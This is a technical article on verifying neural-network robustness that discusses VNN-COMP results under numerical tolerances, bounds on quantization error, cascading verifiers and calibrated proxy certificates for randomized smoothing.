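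SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs a PGD attack and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. On these benchmarks, a standard attack is usually enough to show that a score is negative, but proving that a score is positive often takes much more work.

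### Certificates close to zero

A proof about a network normally assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round every operation. Kaulen and colleagues ran the same counterexamples on different hardware and sometimes got different outputs, so an input violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore evaluated the 2025 competition twice, once with an exact check and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001.

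The tolerance raised the number of incorrect results from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 0 to 2 for PyRAT. α,β-CROWN had none with or without the tolerance. The additional errors occurred when these tools reported a property as proved but another tool supplied a counterexample within the tolerance.

These proofs may still be correct. According to the 2026 report, relaxing the constraints changes the problem. If the smallest margin is 0.0000005, the network is robust, but an input with that margin counts as a counterexample under the relaxed rule. The verifier that proved robustness and the one that found the input can both be right. The extra 18 cases for CORA do show that a network can be certified even when its margin is extremely small, which a yes-or-no result doesn't reveal.

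The 2026 competition changed the rule so that a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute its output in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof.

Under the new rule, CORA and α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result each, while NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58. PyRAT, NNV and Vibecheck had none. These counts include both wrong proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples. One newcomer, Agate, had 955 incorrect results, which its developer attributes largely to a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

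A count of zero does not rule out false proofs, because the organisers usually learn that a proof is false only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One benchmark, SAT ReLU, avoids this problem by building 100 networks from logic puzzles with known answers, using constructions like those in the NP-hardness proof by Katz and colleagues. For ordinary networks, the organisers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check. Anyone can already check a counterexample by running the network.

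SobolBox can make a different error, which higher numerical precision would not fix. It samples inputs, uses optimisation to look for extreme outputs, and may report that a property holds if it finds no violation. This treats a positive upper bound U as a certificate. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, the exact check found 55 of its results incorrect, and the check with a tolerance found 437 incorrect.

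### How much error a score can absorb

A sufficiently large score protects the prediction from numerical errors. Suppose each logit of the deployed network differs from its exact value by at most η on the whole perturbation set. In the worst case, the predicted class's logit falls by η and the rival's rises by η, so the margin loses 2η. The verifier may also make rounding errors, which could place its lower bound L up to τ too high. The prediction is safe if

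L > 2η + τ.

If the verifier is exact, a score of 0.5 tolerates an error of almost 0.25 in each logit. A certificate alone guarantees no such tolerance. Rounding errors in ordinary floating-point arithmetic are small, and any score well above them is enough to protect against them. But the comparison must use the particular network's errors, because a fixed tolerance such as 0.0001 means something different when all the logits are very small.

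*Quantization* is a harder test because it stores a network's weights and intermediate values as integers with only a few bits, which saves memory and time but causes much larger errors. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds how far the outputs of the original and quantized networks can differ over a perturbation set.

The quantized network rounds each intermediate value to the nearest step and limits it to a fixed range, so ReLU becomes a staircase with a flat top. Debbas and colleagues enclose this staircase between two parallel lines, so each affected neuron adds one generator, much as an unstable ReLU does in DeepZ. They propagate one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantized one, then subtract one from the other.

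They tested ten of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits. The table shows the average width of an output's error interval. DRA-Sym, an earlier method, tracks the difference between the two networks through the layers.

| Perturbation size | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | DRA-Sym |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13/256 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
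| 19/256 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26/256 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

If two outputs have error intervals of this width centred on zero, the width is also the score needed to guarantee that they keep their order, because the higher output can fall by half the width while the lower one rises by half. With constrained zonotopes, the original network would need a score above 1.4 at the smallest perturbation size and above about 706 at the largest. The rule is still correct at the largest size, but a threshold of 706 is hardly usable.

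Much of that width does not come from quantization. At 19/256, both kinds of zonotope give almost the same width for 6 bits as for 10, although the four extra bits make the rounding steps 16 times finer. Some of the remaining error may be real, since the quantized networks limit intermediate values to about 4 at every bit width. But DRA-Sym's bounds are also valid and 40% narrower, so at least 40% of the constrained zonotopes' width must be slack.

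There is a better way to use these zonotopes for robustness. Suppose the margin ranges from l to u on the original network's zonotope, and its lowest value on the quantized network's zonotope is q. Because the zonotopes vary independently, the subtraction allows the margin to fall by as much as u − q. Taking this off the original score l leaves

l − (u − q) = q − (u − l),

which is never higher than q. But q is already a valid lower bound on the quantized network's score. Going through the original network wastes the whole range u − l. An engineer who deploys a quantized network should therefore compute its score directly, as long as the perturbation set includes the rounding of the inputs. The error bounds remain useful for judging how faithfully the quantized network reproduces the original, which is what Debbas and colleagues designed them for.

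### Cascading verification

If several sound verifiers give lower bounds on the same score, the highest is also a valid lower bound, and a single positive bound is enough for a certificate. Maleki and colleagues use this in a cascade that first tries a verifier that needs little compute, then runs a more demanding one only if the first fails.

Their slower verifier uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that can represent relations between pairs of neurons. It gives tighter bounds than linear programming but takes much longer. A stepwise version starts with few constraints and adds more until the bound becomes positive. Each new constraint removes points from the over-approximation, so the bound can only improve. A faster version keeps only the most effective constraints. Maleki and colleagues report that cascading reduces the running time by up to about 90%.

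In the paper's introductory example on MNIST, the slow verifier alone certified 22% of images in 156 minutes, while the cascade certified 36% in 72 minutes. Attacks showed that at most 48% of the images could be robust, so the cascade left 12% of the images undecided.

Maleki and colleagues explain that the cascade certified more images because the semidefinite solver often failed to converge. Had it always converged, the tighter semidefinite verifier should have certified every image that the looser one did, and the cascade would only have saved time. The looser verifier certified 14% of the images, the semidefinite verifier 22%, and the cascade 36%, which is exactly the sum of the two. If all three figures come from the same images and settings, no image was certified by both verifiers. The example therefore supports having a fallback more than it supports the accuracy of semidefinite bounds.

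A cascade of verifiers could certify still more inputs if it compared scores instead of verdicts. Suppose one verifier gives lower bounds of 0.3 and −0.2 against two rival classes, and another gives −0.1 and 0.4. Neither verifier can certify the input alone, but the first rules out one rival and the second rules out the other, so together they prove that the prediction is stable.

Stopping early makes it even harder to compare inputs by their lower bounds, because the bounds may come from different verifiers.

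### Cheap proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues go further and replace the slow certificate with a quick test that can be wrong. The test adds one sample of noise to the input, runs the network once, and accepts the prediction if the confidence in the top class exceeds a threshold. Because it measures confidence at a single point and doesn't take the minimum over a perturbation set, the test doesn't prove robustness by itself, and the guarantee comes from how they choose the threshold.

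The method runs the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs. Approving an input that has a certificate can't be a mistake, so the method then searches for the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the inputs without certificates. The aim is for the proxy to approve a changed prediction on at most 5% of future inputs, including perturbed ones.

An attacker can make approval more likely by choosing the perturbation, so the limit on the calibration inputs must be below 5%. The smoothing formula gives this limit as Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). The table compares the limit with results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, where "Error" is the measured false-approval rate.

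| Radius | Smoothing certifies | Proxy approves | Error | Calibration limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | – | – | 0.08% |

There is no result at 0.75 because 500 calibration inputs are too few. To be safe, the method adds one imaginary mistake to those it observes, so the lowest possible rate with 500 inputs is 1/501, or 0.2%, which is above the limit. A threshold could pass only with about 1,200 inputs or more.

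The proxy approves an input with one run of the network instead of 1,950. Choosing the class still takes 50 runs, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51, a factor of 39. Zargarbashi and colleagues also test a fallback version, which runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. At a radius of 0.14, it uses 829 runs on average and approves 72.35% of images, while smoothing certifies 70.06%. The difference of 2.29 percentage points equals the error rate, so the additional approvals are for images that smoothing does not certify.

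A margin or robustness score could replace the confidence in such a test. The score's arbitrary unit would then not matter, because calibration would scale the threshold with the logits. On networks small enough for the overall score to be computed, a positive score could also replace smoothing as the certificate for the calibration inputs.

The 5% limit applies to wrong approvals as a share of all inputs, not of approved inputs. If the proxy approves half the inputs, up to a tenth of its approvals may be wrong, and this share rises as approvals become rarer. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested the method on a news classifier, where an attacker may insert words or parts of words. For five insertions, the proxy approved only 4.5% of the texts, so it would meet their default 5% limit on those texts even if every approval were wrong.
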